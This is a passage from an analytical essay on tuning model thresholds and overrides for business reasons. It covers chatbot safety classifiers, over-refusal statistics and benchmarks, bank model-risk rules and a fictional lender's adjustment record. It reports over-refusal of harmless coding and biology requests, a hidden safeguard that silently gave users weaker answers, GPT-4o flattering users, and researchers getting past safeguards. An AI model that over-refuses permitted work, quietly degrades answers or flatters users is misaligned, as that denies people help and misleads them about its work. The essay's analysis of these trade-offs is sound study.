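Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to flag some requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin", and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes it as much larger than in any earlier launch. The company gave a partly commercial reason. It wanted to make the model widely available quickly, and could not yet build a classifier precise enough to do that with fewer mistakes. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for better safeguards would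 have delayed the general release by weeks or months.

Growth targets led people to approve more loans at the European bank and to raise more offers at Zillow. Anthropic also wanted to reach many users quickly, but this led it to set a threshold that blocked more requests, because it could launch early only with broad blocking. The fallback to a weaker model made broad blocking easier to accept, since a weaker model's answer is usually better than none. A wrong flag therefore does less harm, which in the cost formula justifies flagging more requests.

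### The export controls

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everybody. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

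Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

Those extra refusals may not have improved safety much. Anthropic reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If so, programmers lost some access to Fable 5 because of refusals that blocked help already available elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but it also reports that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

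Users noticed the change after the model returned. *Fable's return and fallout* describes complaints about restricted coding tasks and blocked questions on basic biology, and some users thought the model had become worse. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a software blog (paddo, 2026), reports that an outside benchmark showed the model was unchanged and a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

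### An 85% drop in biology fallbacks

In August, Anthropic announced that it had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. It had spent several weeks rewriting the rules the classifier learns from, consulting experts and retraining the classifier. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) treats the change as a loosening, whereas Anthropic presents it as an improvement in precision.

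Both could be right. A newly trained classifier may be better at telling a question about lab results from one about making a pathogen, and Anthropic may also have accepted a smaller safety margin. The company says it verified that the new classifier would still generally flag harmful requests and research that could be misused. But Anthropic does not give the share of harmful requests caught before and after the change, so readers cannot tell the last two rows of the table apart.

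A third way to reduce false positives is to change the policy on what to block. Unlike Fable 5, Fable 5.1, released in September, lets all users search source code for security flaws, because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. Under the new policy, Fable 5's refusals to do this work would count as false positives, so Fable 5.1 would have fewer of them even if its classifier were no better at judging requests.

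Some evidence suggests that the classifier also improved. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, a published report on the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks much less purely defensive coding than Fable 5's did, while flagging all the harmful examples in the company's test. Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin because the model was better at hacking, and Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more often than those of Opus 5, a less capable model.

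Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing them gives an unusually direct measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. paddo reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, because the cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Customers care about such losses. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggests that a successful release no longer depends only on a more intelligent model, and that developers must also address customers' concerns. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), by November organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for the version with looser safeguards. This can reduce wrongful refusals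 without the company giving less weight to harm. A request from a verified laboratory is less likely to be malicious than the same request from a stranger, so it can pass under the same threshold.

### Switches that users could not see

Fable 5 originally had another safeguard for requests about building advanced AI models. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the model gave worse answers to these. Anthropic had disclosed this in the system card, as Silicon Canals notes, but the chatbot did not tell users when it gave them a worse answer.

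After criticism, Anthropic decided to send these requests to Opus 4.8 and tell the user each time. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes the company's explanation for hiding the safeguard at first. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, which allowed the company to release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic concluded that hiding it was "the wrong tradeoff".

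The argument for hiding the safeguard has some merit, since fewer false positives mean fewer harmless users are affected. But those users are worse off than if they had been refused, because they may take a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best work and not ask elsewhere. A researcher comparing chatbots could also publish a misleading result.

OpenAI has faced similar complaints about ChatGPT. A self-published study, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, examined technical data that ChatGPT sent to the user's browser. The data appeared to show an automatic switch to a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety". The study argues that ordinary emotional or personal messages, not only acute distress, triggered the switch.

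OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would route some sensitive conversations to other models. Nick Turley said later that month that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The router's existence is therefore not in dispute, but the claim about how readily it switched rests on examples chosen by one outsider. Those examples can show that it sometimes reacted to mild messages, but not how often.

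### Refusal rates in system cards

Readers can tell an improvement from a moved threshold much more easily when developers publish both kinds of error. Two comparisons from Anthropic illustrate this, the first in its *Claude 4.1 System Card* and the second on its transparency website (Anthropic, 2026).

| Models compared | Harmful requests refused or handled safely | Harmless requests refused or not helped with |
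|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, single requests | 97.27%, then 98.76% | 0.05%, then 0.08% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5, security-related coding | 66.6%, then 84.3% | 11.3%, then 1.1% |

Haiku 5.5 did better on both measures. Moving a threshold normally improves one measure and worsens the other, so the newer model probably got better at telling the two kinds of request apart. The test used only 61 harmful and 61 permitted requests, repeated ten times each, so the size of the gain is less certain. Opus 4.1 refused slightly more of both kinds, as a more cautious model would, but the difference on permitted requests was within the margin of error.

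Claude Sonnet 5 is a clearer example of the trade-off. Anthropic found that the model refused malicious security-related coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused more harmless ones. These results alone cannot show whether the model's judgement improved.

Rates this low can be hard to interpret. Haiku 5.5 refused 0.33% of legitimate questions about elections, which is one question out of 300, and its predecessor refused none. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card, alignment and safety* describes Opus 4.5's rate of 0.23% as meaningfully worse than the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Opus 4.1. But Anthropic's earlier card reported 0.13% for Opus 4.1 only in its standard mode and 0.08% overall, so the comparison depends on which settings are used.

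The figures also leave out much of what users experience. Fable 5.1's system card says the model rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics, but Anthropic ran those tests without the classifiers used in the finished product. The result therefore would not count a nurse's harmless question that the classifiers sent to a weaker model.

The same card shows how much a system prompt can reduce harmful responses. Without one, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests. On Anthropic's website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, the figure was 99.53%. The failure rate was about eleven times lower, without retraining. To judge whether this was a pure gain, one would also need the refusal rate on harmless requests with the same prompt.

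OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give what it calls safe completions, which make refusals harder to count. Instead of simply answering or refusing, the model aims to be as helpful as OpenAI's safety policy allows. For example, a chatbot might explain how a poison affects the body but leave out how to make it. This is probably better for most users than a flat refusal, but the refusal rate could then fall because the chatbot gives more partial answers, not because it withholds less.

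OpenAI said its safeguards for GPT-5.6 aimed to hinder malicious use at scale while allowing everyday security work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use those. This is sensible, since a model that reasons for longer may refuse different requests. Product announcements are less informative. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) for 21 September to 30 October cover the arrival of GPT-6, flashcards and locked chats, but have no entry on how often ChatGPT refuses. Its refusals may not have changed in that period, but users could not tell from the notes.

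### Over-refusal benchmarks

Independent benchmarks often report far higher rates. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests how models respond to spoken requests that sound harmful but aren't. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of them and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4%. The researchers chose requests likely to cause mistakes, so the results are useful for comparing models but don't show how often the models refuse ordinary requests. Estimating how many users get a wrongful refusal requires a sample of real requests.

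A chatbot could get a perfect score for over-refusal by answering everything, so *AOR-Bench* also tests truly harmful speech and combines the two results into one score. This prevents the simplest way of gaming the test, but any combined score implies a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is.

The study also found that changing the system prompt could noticeably shift a model's over-refusal rate, though not always in a predictable direction. Asking for more scrutiny made some models refuse more, but had little effect on others and reduced refusals in some categories. A developer who edits a system prompt to hit a particular refusal rate should therefore measure the result, because wording is a much less reliable control than a numerical threshold.

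Scores also depend on what counts as a refusal. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) uses another AI model to judge whether a refusal was unwarranted. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* uses a five-point scale, from a direct answer to a response that rejects even safe related requests. A polite answer that omits the key detail gets a 2. Whether a benchmark counts that answer as a refusal could change a model's ranking, especially if the model was trained to give partial answers.

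Some over-refusal seems avoidable without making a model less safe. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) tested a new method on five datasets. The method reduced refusals of harmless requests by 10.35% on average, while refusals of malicious requests rose by 0.13%. Loosening a threshold would have reduced both kinds of refusal. The result weakens the argument that developers must accept more harm to get fewer wrongful refusals, although a method that works on test questions may work less well against people trying to defeat it.

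### Romance, erotica and competition

The evidence that companies loosened limits to win users is strongest for companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or partners. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the decisions, reported that Mark Zuckerberg had pushed Meta to loosen limits on its chatbots to make the bots more engaging. Meta had reportedly exempted romantic role-play from a ban on explicit content. The company denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards and said the newspaper's tests of its chatbots were manufactured.

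That August, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document that had permitted romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, said the passages were mistaken and removed them. The document is firm evidence of what the rules allowed, but the claim that growth was the motive depends on the unnamed sources.

In October 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that the company had made ChatGPT quite restrictive out of concern for users' mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. He said OpenAI would relax the limits and allow erotica for verified adults from December, a plan the company later postponed. His post came in the same month as Turley's memo about competition and daily users. Altman said a more human-like style would be for those who wanted it and was not meant to maximise usage. The timing suggests a business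 motive, but a company with no growth target could also reasonably choose to treat adults as adults.

Character.AI, which hosts companion chatbots, tightened its limits after families sued it over the suicides of teenagers. In November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. That removed the risk for those users but also blocked all their harmless conversations, much like Anthropic's initial block on biology.

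Competition tends to reward companies whose chatbots refuse less often. A customer who is wrongly refused can switch to another chatbot within seconds, while the victim of a cyberattack may never have used the chatbot that helped the attacker. As with Meta's scam ads, most of the harm falls on people outside the company unless courts or regulators shift some of the cost to the company, as the export controls briefly did to Anthropic.

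Wrongful refusals can harm people as well as annoy them. Someone may need help understanding a worrying test result, or a programmer may need to fix a flaw before an attacker finds it. These harms are spread over many people and rarely lead to lawsuits or investigations. A developer may therefore make its chatbot refuse too often under pressure from regulators, or too rarely under pressure from competitors.

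## Recording an adjustment so that others can see it

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 mentioned a safeguard that users of the chatbot could not see, so anyone who read the card could at least learn that it existed. Zillow's investors, U.S. Bank's regulator and Google's advertisers had no comparable document. Banks now have the most detailed rules on recording adjustments, partly because they use models to calculate how much capital they need against losses, and a bank that quietly lowers its estimates of default can end up holding too little.

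### Britain's rules on post-model adjustments

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has set out its expectations in *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23). The statement uses the term "post-model adjustments" for overlays and overrides.

A bank that wants to lower its default estimates should write down why, how it will calculate the adjustment, and what would lead it to reduce or remove the adjustment. If the model is important, senior management should support the adjustment and someone with the right authority should approve it. An independent reviewer should check the data and the reasoning, judge whether the result is plausible, and find out whether the model has a fault that needs repair. The bank should also decide in advance how long an adjustment can last before it has to re-examine the model. If the bank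 keeps needing the same adjustment, the model itself may be badly designed.

The bank should also show results with and without the adjustment whenever it reports them for a decision. For a thousand borrowers like the one in the first loan example, a director would see 100 expected defaults next to the adjusted figure of 69. If one model's output feeds another, the bank should work out how an adjustment to the first affects the second, and warn the people who use the second. The finance department would hear about the offset before it set aside money for defaults. But the principles are about reporting within the bank, so they do not require it to give an outside investor or insurer the same information.

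The PRA defines these adjustments as responses to risks and uncertainties that existing models do not adequately reflect. A sales target is neither a risk nor an uncertainty, so a bank that lowers its estimates to make more loans has no permitted reason to record. The principles also expect model owners to show a clear link between adjustments and the model's limitations, so the bank would have a weak argument if it claimed that the reduction falls outside the definition and therefore outside the rules.

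Citing an improving economy would be easier. The reviewer would then have to judge whether the evidence supports an offset of that size.

Under SS1/23, a bank should also consider applying the relevant parts of the principles to any decision rule that is complex and has a material effect on the business. Meta's mixture of bans, penalty bids and strike counts would probably qualify if a bank used it. A single cut-off of 7% is too simple to qualify, but the PRA still expects clearly documented controls over such rules.

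### "Commercial expectations" in the United Arab Emirates

Under *Input and Output Overrides*, from the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), a bank must not ignore the outputs of an approved model, even if they are "not meeting commercial expectations". It must consider them independently of the interests of its business lines.

Read literally, this forbids a bank from recording 6.9% for a 10% borrower to increase sales, but it may allow the bank to raise its cut-off. If the bank records the 10% risk and decides to accept it, it has taken the model's output into account rather than replaced it with 6.9%. A strict supervisor might still object to the higher cut-off if the sales department had chosen it.

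The standard covers changes to a model's inputs as well as its outputs. Banks must limit how often staff override either one and by how much, and the risk department must review overrides made by business lines before they take effect. Senior management and the board receive reports on overrides. If staff frequently make large overrides, the bank must recalibrate or replace the model.

Rules like these could have helped the European bank whose loan officers re-entered applicants' debts until the rating passed. A regular report to the board would have made the pattern much harder to miss, if the bank counted a re-entered debt as an override rather than as a corrected typing error.

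### The American guidance of 2011 and its replacement

American regulators once asked for similar reports. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7). It told banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden cases turned out. Under the guidance, a high rate of overrides was often a sign that the model needed work, as were overrides that consistently improved the results.

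The two agencies also warned that a model's users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. Users may even conclude that the model is safe because the decisions based on it look profitable. A sales manager will complain about a model that refuses too many good customers but has little reason to report one that approves too many bad ones. So the agencies told banks to look at the motives behind users' suggestions and to seek criticism from people outside the business line.

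Much of the 2011 discussion of adjustments was about conservative ones, which make a model's results look worse to allow for uncertainty. The agencies asked banks to justify even these, because an adjustment that seems cautious in one model may not be cautious in another. A growth offset makes the results look better, so it seems to need at least as much justification.

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this text with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. The new guidance is 12 pages long, down from 21. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against violations of the law and unsafe practices.

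SR 26-2 mentions overlays twice, saying that a model that no longer performs as expected may need one and that a bank's analysis of a model it has bought can support one. It does not mention overrides. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the analysis of overrides among the topics the agencies dropped. The closest remaining advice is to compare a model's results with real outcomes when its design relies heavily on expert judgment, and to document changes made to customise a purchased model. Neither would lead a bank to count how often its staff reverse a model's answers.

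SR 26-2 also drops the warning about users' motives. It says that managers may raise questions "particularly when the outcomes are unexpected", and describes this as constructive engagement. It does briefly mention conflicts of interest, such as those between the people who build models and those who check them.

The new definition of a model excludes deterministic rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Taken literally, this excludes a cut-off chosen to reach a sales figure, but not necessarily one based on the cost of defaults and lost customers, which rests on at least some economic theory. Oddly, a bank can therefore argue more easily that the guidance does not apply if it has given its cut-off less thought. Even a well-reasoned cut-off may be too simple to count as a model, because the definition covers only complex methods.

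There was a reasonable case for shorter guidance. According to Orrick, banks and the OCC had complained that examiners and banks were applying the old text more rigidly than the agencies intended, especially at small banks. Well-run banks will probably keep tracking overrides because the results are useful, but the change removes one outside reason for a bank with an aggressive sales department to do so.

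### Generative AI in American banks

SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can act on its own. The OCC said in April that the three agencies would soon issue a formal request for information on banks' use of AI, including these systems. The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that regulators were already questioning banks in private and that the formal request was still planned. The agencies do not appear to have issued it since.

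The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, partly fills the gap for the agency's own examiners. It is a framework for examining banks' use of AI, including in lending decisions and fraud detection. The agency now calls AI "super intelligence" in line with an executive order.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the parts of the framework that concern records. A bank may document what a system is and is not designed to do, who owns it and which actions it can take. Internal reports may include significant changes and exceptions to controls. These practices are optional because the framework sets no requirements for banks.

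The OCC (2026) treats simple rules more sensibly than SR 26-2 does. It points out that a simple rules-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. By the same reasoning, it is more important to record a one-line cut-off that decides thousands of loans than a complicated model that nobody acts on.

### What European platforms must disclose about feeds

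The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, such as social networks, to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. They must name the most significant criteria used for ranking and give the reasons for their relative importance.

Those reasons could reveal a business target. If a platform raised the weight on comments because more users then came back the next day, a candid explanation would include that reason. The platform could instead write that comments help it find posts that are meaningful to users, a claim vague enough to be hard to disprove. The law does not require the platform to publish the weights, and a list of general criteria may leave out one-off boosts such as TikTok's heated videos.

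X's published code includes weights but not the reasons for them. Google's court-ordered disclosures cover changes to its ad auctions, and a general description of a ranking can easily omit such changes.

Regulators can learn more than users because they can require the largest platforms to explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms. Test results are probably the best evidence of a target, because they show which measure the company used when it chose one set of weights over another.

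### The SCHUFA ruling and the AI Act

A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it described the method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. European data protection law restricts significant decisions about people that are made by machines alone, but SCHUFA argued that it made no such decisions because it only supplied scores to lenders.

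In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The court worried that if only the lender were responsible, an applicant might not get an explanation from anyone, because a lender usually doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

The ruling makes it harder for an agency that adds an offset to its scores to leave the legal consequences to its customers.

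In a February 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month. The court said people are entitled to an understandable account of the procedure actually applied, and that a mathematical formula is not enough. Explaining how different personal data would have changed the result may help. An account that left out an offset would hardly describe the procedure actually applied.

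These rights are most useful to people a lender refuses. If an offset helped a borrower get a loan, the borrower has little reason to ask about it. An investor who buys the loan may lose money because of the offset, but has no right to an explanation because the data are about the borrower.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to requiring a record of targets. It treats systems that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and their developers must document what each system is designed to optimise for, along with the main design choices and later changes. Authorities can request these documents, but the public cannot. If a bank buys a model and adds its own offset, the developer's documents may not cover the offset. The high-risk category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. The Act set these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed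 delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots, have had a similar duty to record what a new model is designed to optimise for. A reward for thumbs-up clicks seems to belong in that record, which the Commission's AI Office can request.

### System cards and published rules for chatbots

The public has to rely mainly on what developers choose to publish. System cards may report refusal rates, but they rarely give training reward weights, classifier thresholds or the growth figures that managers considered before a launch. They also tend to accompany major releases. OpenAI did not announce its April 2025 update to GPT-4o in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

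Some developers also publish documents describing how a chatbot should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec says the chatbot should not be sycophantic, and later versions add that it should not pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. Anthropic's document, called a constitution, acknowledges that Claude is central to the company's commercial success.

These documents make failures easier to recognise. When GPT-4o began to flatter its users, anyone could see that it was breaking OpenAI's published rules, so the company could hardly defend the flattery as intended. But the documents describe the behaviour a developer wants, and the training rewards may encourage different behaviour.

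### A model adjustment record

Together, these rules cover most of what a good record needs, but none requires a separate line naming the business target. The example below adds one. Larkfield, a fictional lender, makes loans of €10,000. A good loan earns €700 and a default costs €9,300, so its cut-off is 7%. Its managers propose multiplying every applicant's odds of default by two thirds, because they think the model is too pessimistic and because they want to make more loans.

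To fill in the record, Larkfield has to separate the two reasons. Its model predicted that 5.0% of last year's 20,000 borrowers would default, and 4.5% did. Those rates correspond to odds of 0.0526 and 0.0471, so the evidence supports multiplying the model's odds by about 0.895. That would lower an applicant's estimate from 10% to 9.0%.

The rest of the proposal is about growth and belongs in the cut-off. Larkfield can approve exactly the applicants its managers wanted by raising the cut-off to 9.2%. Under the cost formula, this means valuing each extra loan at €220 on top of what the loan earns, since (700 + 220) / 10,000 is 9.2%.

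| Field | Correction | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Date entered | 12 January 2026 | 12 January 2026 |
| Change | Multiply the odds of default by 0.895 | Raise the cut-off from 7% to 9.2% |
| Raw estimate for a sample applicant | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Adjusted estimate | 9.0% | 9.0% (this entry does not change it) |
| Reason | 5.0% predicted, 4.5% defaulted | Each new customer should bring €220 of later business |
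| Business target served | None | 10% more loans a quarter |
| Owner | Head of credit modelling | Head of consumer lending |
| Approver | Chief risk officer, after independent review | Board risk committee |
| Measured effect by 31 March | 200 more loans, 13 of them expected to default | 500 more loans, 40 of them expected to default |
| Expiry | 31 December 2026 | 30 June 2026 |

The board can now see that, at an average default risk of 8%, Larkfield expects to lose €100 on each of the 500 loans, or €50,000 in total, before counting any later business. If the new customers take out few further loans, the €220 estimate was too optimistic and the board should let the entry expire. Larkfield will have to replace the expected defaults with actual ones as it learns of them.

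Larkfield should also keep the raw and adjusted estimates in each loan file and pass both to anyone who buys or insures the loan. An insurer that refuses risks above 8% would have accepted the sample applicant if it had seen only the 6.9% estimate, but will decline when it also sees the 9.0% estimate.

When an entry expires, the setting should return to its previous value unless someone renews the approval. Former Zillow employees said its overlay stayed in place after the company was on course to reach its annual goal. If the overlay had had an expiry date, someone would have had to justify keeping it.

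A recorded reason can still be a bad one. U.S. Bank gave a reason in its minutes for ending its tests below the alert threshold, but its own analysis did not support that reason. Larkfield should therefore attach its evidence so that a reviewer can redo the calculation. Because of the S&P case, Larkfield should also make an entry when it postpones a model update supported by its tests.

A chatbot often has no raw estimate to write down, so the record needs some changes. The developer could instead record the weight of a reward and compare versions trained with and without that reward. It could also list the measures it used to choose between candidate versions. If OpenAI's employees are right about HH, the entry for HH would have listed daily return visits as a reason to release it and the Model Behavior team's concerns as a reason not to.

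### Cost, secrecy and fraud

Recording adjustments takes time, and a large bank may have hundreds of models. Writing a ten-line entry is quick, but measuring the adjustment's effect and having it reviewed independently take longer. If the process is too slow, staff may leave a known error in a model to avoid the paperwork, or make the change somewhere that needs no entry.

The PRA would match the effort of recording an adjustment to the importance of the model, which seems right. Software can record every change to a setting automatically, and people need to write an explanation only for the larger ones. A company should add up small changes before deciding what counts as large.

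Trade secrecy is a stronger objection to publishing a record than to keeping one. Larkfield's offset reveals little about how its model works, but a competitor that knew Larkfield's exact cut-off could pursue the customers just above it. Larkfield can show the full record to its board and its regulator, give a loan's buyer the figures for that loan, and tell the public only that it adjusts its estimates and why. The Court of Justice similarly ruled in the Dun & Bradstreet case that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

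Preventing fraud is the best reason to keep some numbers private. A money launderer who knew the exact score that triggers an alert could split up payments to stay below it. When the EU required platforms in 2019 to explain their rankings to business users, it exempted information that would, with reasonable certainty, let people deceive consumers by manipulating search results. X also cited security when it withheld its weights.

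Keeping a threshold secret is less effective against people who can try repeatedly. The European bank's loan officers could find a passing combination of income and debts within minutes, and scammers can test an advertising platform in much the same way with new accounts. The risk of fraud also doesn't justify hiding a threshold from a supervisor. U.S. Bank concealed its alert caps from the OCC, which would have used them only to check whether the bank was looking for money laundering.

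## Testing for an adjustment and separating it from the estimate

U.S. Bank's regulator did not know that the bank capped its alerts, so it could not ask about the caps. Anyone who suspects an unrecorded adjustment has to look for its effects, and how much they can prove depends on what they have access to. An employee with complete logs can switch the adjustment off and rerun old cases. An investor may have only the recorded estimates and the later defaults, and a member of the public can usually only watch what a service does.

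### Rerunning old cases

A complete log records each case's inputs, the model version, its raw estimate, any adjustment, the cut-off and the decision. With this log, an analyst can run every past case twice, with and without the adjustment. Most decisions will be the same both times, so the adjustment's direct effect is limited to the cases where the decision changes.

Suppose the lender that cut everyone's estimated odds of default by a third finds 600 loans that it would have refused without this offset. Because it made these loans, it knows how they turned out. If 51 borrowers defaulted, and each repaid loan earns 7 while each default costs 93, the offset lost the lender 900. Because of the offset, the lender also gave credit to 549 people who repaid, and 51 people have a default on their records.

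Attribution is harder when there are two adjustments. Suppose the lender also raised its cut-off from 7% to 10.1%, which on its own would have let in the same 600 people. The table shows the number of approvals under each combination.

| | Cut-off of 7% | Cut-off of 10.1% |
|---|---|---|
| No offset | 5,000 | 5,600 |
| Offset | 5,600 | 6,400 |

Together the two changes added 1,400 loans. An analyst who starts with neither change and adds the offset will attribute 600 loans to it, but one who starts with both and removes the offset will attribute 800. Averaging the two figures gives 700 for each change, which adds up to the right total. It is better to show all four results: neither change, each change alone, and both. Either change alone lets in the same 600 people, so a director can see that the other 800 loans needed both changes.

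Some organisations have done this kind of rerun. Upstart's monitor compared approval rates with and without the company's overlays, and U.S. Bank reanalysed six months of transactions without its alert caps.

A rerun assumes that people would have behaved the same way without the adjustment. Zillow could work out what it would have offered for a house without the overlay, but not whether the owner would have accepted. Google's advertisers might have bid differently if squashing had not raised their prices. A company can avoid this problem by leaving the adjustment off for a small random share of cases from the start. If Zillow had made 2% of its offers without the overlay, it could have compared acceptance rates and losses.

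The logs also have to include the original inputs. The European bank's official system kept only a loan officer's last attempt at rating an applicant, so anyone rerunning the model from those files would have used the altered debt figures and found nothing wrong.

### Testing recorded estimates against outcomes

An investor who bought the loans cannot rerun anything, but can count defaults. Take the 1,000 borrowers whom the lender recorded at 6.9%. If that figure were right, about 69 of them should default, and the number would vary by chance with a standard deviation of

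√(1,000 × 0.069 × 0.931) = 8.0

In fact, 100 default, which is 31 more than expected, or about 3.9 standard errors. Chance alone would produce an excess this large less than once in a thousand times.

The same data give an estimate of the offset. The investor assumes that the true log-odds equal the recorded log-odds plus a constant, c, and looks for the value of c that best fits the defaults. Statisticians call this a logistic regression with the slope fixed at one, and it is the procedure that the stroke researchers used to correct their models. Here every loan has the same recorded risk, so the regression reduces to a subtraction:

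c = ln(0.100 / 0.900) − ln(0.069 / 0.931) = 0.405

Adding 0.405 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by 1.5, which reverses the lender's cut of a third. The multiplier is estimated from only 100 defaults, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1.2 to 1.8, and the investor could not tell a cut of a third from a cut of a quarter.

If the loans have a range of recorded risks, the investor can also estimate the slope. A slope close to one suggests that all the estimates moved by the same amount. If the lender had lowered only the estimates just above its cut-off, its safest loans would still default at the recorded rate, and no single constant would describe the change.

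The figure of 3.9 standard errors is too high because the calculation treats the loans as independent, but a bad year hurts many borrowers at once. If the default rate on such loans typically varies by 1.5 percentage points from year to year, the standard deviation rises from 8 to 17, and the excess falls to 1.8 standard errors.

A recession could produce the same result as the offset. Suppose 6.9% was an honest and accurate estimate when the lender made the loans, but unemployment then rose and increased everyone's odds of default by half. About 100 borrowers would default, and the regression would again give 0.405. Adding more loans from the same period would make the measurement of the shift more precise but wouldn't show what caused it.

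A lender usually introduces an offset on a particular day, and loans approved the week before and the week after will go through the same recession. A sudden gap between their default rates, relative to their recorded risks, suggests that the lender changed something, although it could have been a well-intentioned update to the model. Only the stored raw estimate can show whether the lender adjusted the model's output. If the loan file contains 10.0% before adjustment and 6.9% after it, the lender lowered the number. If the raw estimate was also 6.9%, either the model was wrong or the economy changed. This is the main practical reason to keep both figures in an adjustment record.

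### The Weather Channel's 20% forecasts

Weather forecasts are much easier to test than predictions about loans because the outcome is known within days. Bickel and Kim's 2008 paper *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* checked 169,163 forecasts by The Weather Channel, an American television network and website, for 42 places in the United States between November 2004 and January 2006.

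The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain in 4,930 same-day forecasts. Bickel and Kim tested these forecasts as in the loan example, using a 99% range. If the forecasts were right, it should have rained between 18.5% and 21.5% of the time, but it rained only 5.5% of the time, or about 270 times instead of 986.

The stated odds were therefore more than four times the true odds. But same-day forecasts of 40% to 90% were about right, so the error was not a constant offset. Applying the correction needed for the 20% forecasts to every forecast would change an accurate 50% forecast to 19%.

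Bickel and Kim suggested that the editing software might be responsible. The Weather Channel's forecasters started from computer forecasts and edited the description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than changing the probabilities directly. The software then changed the underlying numbers only as much as needed to fit the new words. Any probability up to 29% counted as dry, so the software seems to have treated these low figures as nearly interchangeable.

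In a passage from his book quoted by Econlib, the writer Nate Silver said the exaggeration was deliberate and done for commercial reasons, because viewers blame the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic but hardly notice when forecast rain doesn't come. Bruce Rose of The Weather Channel told him that with an unbiased forecast, "we'd probably be in trouble". *the weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012) quotes a version of the passage that describes Rose as a former vice president of the company.

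Rose had also explained the forecasting process to Bickel and Kim, so both explanations depend partly on the same person. Both could be true, since a company has little reason to fix a software quirk that benefits it. Same-day forecasts were too high by an average of 8.6 percentage points from April to September, but by only 2.9 points in the colder months. This seasonal pattern doesn't help to separate the explanations, because people have more picnics in summer and forecasters probably also add more isolated thunder then.

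The forecasts for more than six days ahead are more informative because staff rarely edited them, so they show roughly what the computers produced alone. On average, the forecasts for eight days ahead were too high by 5.2 points, so human editing was not the only source of exaggerated rain. The edited forecasts were also much more accurate overall, so the editing improved the forecasts as a whole while making the low ones worse. However, forecasts for today and for next week are too different for a clean comparison. Comparing the computer's figure with the edited figure for the same place and day would give far better evidence.

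Viewers who disliked getting wet could have allowed for that themselves. Someone who cancels a garden party when the chance of rain reaches 15% would have cancelled on every day with a 20% forecast, although about 19 in 20 of those days were dry.

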